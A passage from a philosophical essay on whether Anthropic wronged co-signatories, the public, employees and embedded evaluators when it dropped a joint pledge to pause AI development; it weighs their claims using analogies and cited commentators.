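A company may not need every other signatory's explicit consent to leave a joint commitment. In *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation*, de Kenessey argues that people can make or retract a joint decision in two ways. They can wait for everyone to accept a proposal, or treat it as accepted unless someone successfully objects. A signatory that wanted to leave could circulate a proposal and allow a month for objections. If the others stayed silent, understanding that silence would count as agreement, it might leave without wronging them. But Anthropic announced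 version 3.0 and put it into effect on the same day, so the other signatories' silence afterwards couldn't count as agreement to a proposal.

On the reliance view, the large companies have a weak claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed themselves in 2025 to match rivals with weaker safeguards, so they can hardly say that they were holding back because they expected Anthropic to pause. A smaller signatory might have a better case if it had delayed a product by six months because it believed that all the signatories would stop at a similar threshold, since it could show how acting on that belief had harmed it.

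If one company breaks a joint commitment, the others wouldn't automatically be free of it. If five flatmates agree on a cleaning rota and one stops cleaning, the other four can tell him off or decide together to scrap the rota, but none of them can stop just because he did. If four of the five stop, though, the last can reasonably say there is no longer a rota to follow.

Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as davidad, who thinks voluntary commitments to slow down made sense in 2024, when they might have been small steps towards a multilateral agreement. Davidad no longer thinks this is plausible. If he is right, the signatories of any joint commitment may have a good reason to end it together, but his argument doesn't show that one of them could end it alone.

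Even if all sixteen companies released one another from the pledge, they couldn't waive the public's claim. Suppose the only two pharmacies in a town announce that neither will sell a risky slimming pill, and residents drop their petition for a ban. The pharmacies can later agree to start selling it, but the residents still have a complaint. This is the distributive objection in another form, because a group's members can't settle what they owe outsiders by agreeing among themselves.

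### Whether employees have a stronger claim than the public

Employees plausibly have a stronger claim than the public because many of them gave up more. The researcher left a permanent post, while most of the public did nothing differently. Employees also helped build the safeguards that the pledge required. An engineer who spent evenings and weekends on them because "we" had promised to stop if they weren't in place may feel that the company has used her work for a different project. Anthropic also knew who its employees were and could have asked whether they had joined because of the pledge.

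But many employees had advantages that outsiders lacked. Some knew long before the public did that the company might change its policy. They could comment on drafts, argue with the people writing them and, if they lost, look for another job. An employee who knew in 2025 that the pause was in doubt and stayed for another year can't blame that year entirely on the old pledge.

Some employees also own shares in the company. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka says that the senior employees who assured him the policy was binding are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. He gives no evidence for the figure, and we can infer little from it about a junior engineer's wealth. Still, dropping a costly restriction may make a company more valuable, so some employees may have profited from the decision they object to, though owning shares doesn't mean they agreed to it.

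Employees can also be consulted about a decision without consenting to it or being able to block it. A landlord might ask his tenants what they think about closing the laundry room, then close it against their wishes. An employee whose objections Anthropic considered and rejected has less reason to complain about secrecy, but just as much reason to complain about losing the pause.

Members of the public had none of these advantages. They will also bear most of the harm if a model causes a catastrophe, and unlike employees they can't resign. But their strongest complaint may be about the risk itself, which a company would have a duty not to impose with or without a pledge. According to Mowshowitz, the Anthropic employee Drake Thomas sees a reasonably strong ethical case for not imposing a material risk of extinction on the planet.

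The public therefore has a stronger claim to protection than an employee who lost her career because of the pledge, though she has a stronger claim to repair. Anthropic can usually meet both claims, since helping one researcher find a new job takes little money away from safety work. If it had to choose, it should put protection first, because more people are in danger, they could lose far more, and most of them never chose to be involved.

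### Evaluators who work inside a company

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators inside their companies. These evaluators share some of a company's daily life without being members of it, and they can come to depend on the company as a result.

Evaluators had already built much of their work around safety pledges. Mowshowitz writes that many people supported METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, because they expected a failed test to trigger a pause. He thinks Anthropic's policy change showed that such commitments don't work. METR also aims more broadly to keep AI's abilities from taking the world by surprise, which doesn't depend on a pause.

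Inside access makes evaluators more vulnerable. Suppose an evaluation group agrees to send four of its twelve staff to work at a developer for a year. It turns down a government contract to do so, and the four learn to use internal tools that nobody else has. In the fifth month, the developer ends the arrangement. The group has lost the contract, and the four have skills they can't use elsewhere.

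The group can object even though it was never part of the company. The two openly agreed to carry out an assessment together, so on Gilbert's account the developer shouldn't have ended the work on its own unless their agreement allowed it to. On Alonso's account, the developer let down people it had encouraged to depend on it. The group doesn't need to claim that the developer owed it a colleague's loyalty, and doing so would harm its work, since readers trust its reports partly because it isn't on the developer's side.

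Developers also depend on evaluators. A developer that gives evaluators access can use their good name to reassure customers and officials, who may then ask fewer questions themselves. Suppose a restaurant invites a respected food inspector into its kitchen and says so on a notice in the window. If it later locks her out, it owes her an explanation, and it must also take down the notice, because diners who have never met her are relying on it.

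Developers and evaluators can settle much of this before the work begins. They could agree on three months' notice before access ends, payment for staff who have turned down other work, and the evaluator's right to announce immediately that its access has ended and why. This right matters most to the public, who would otherwise keep trusting an inspection that had stopped.
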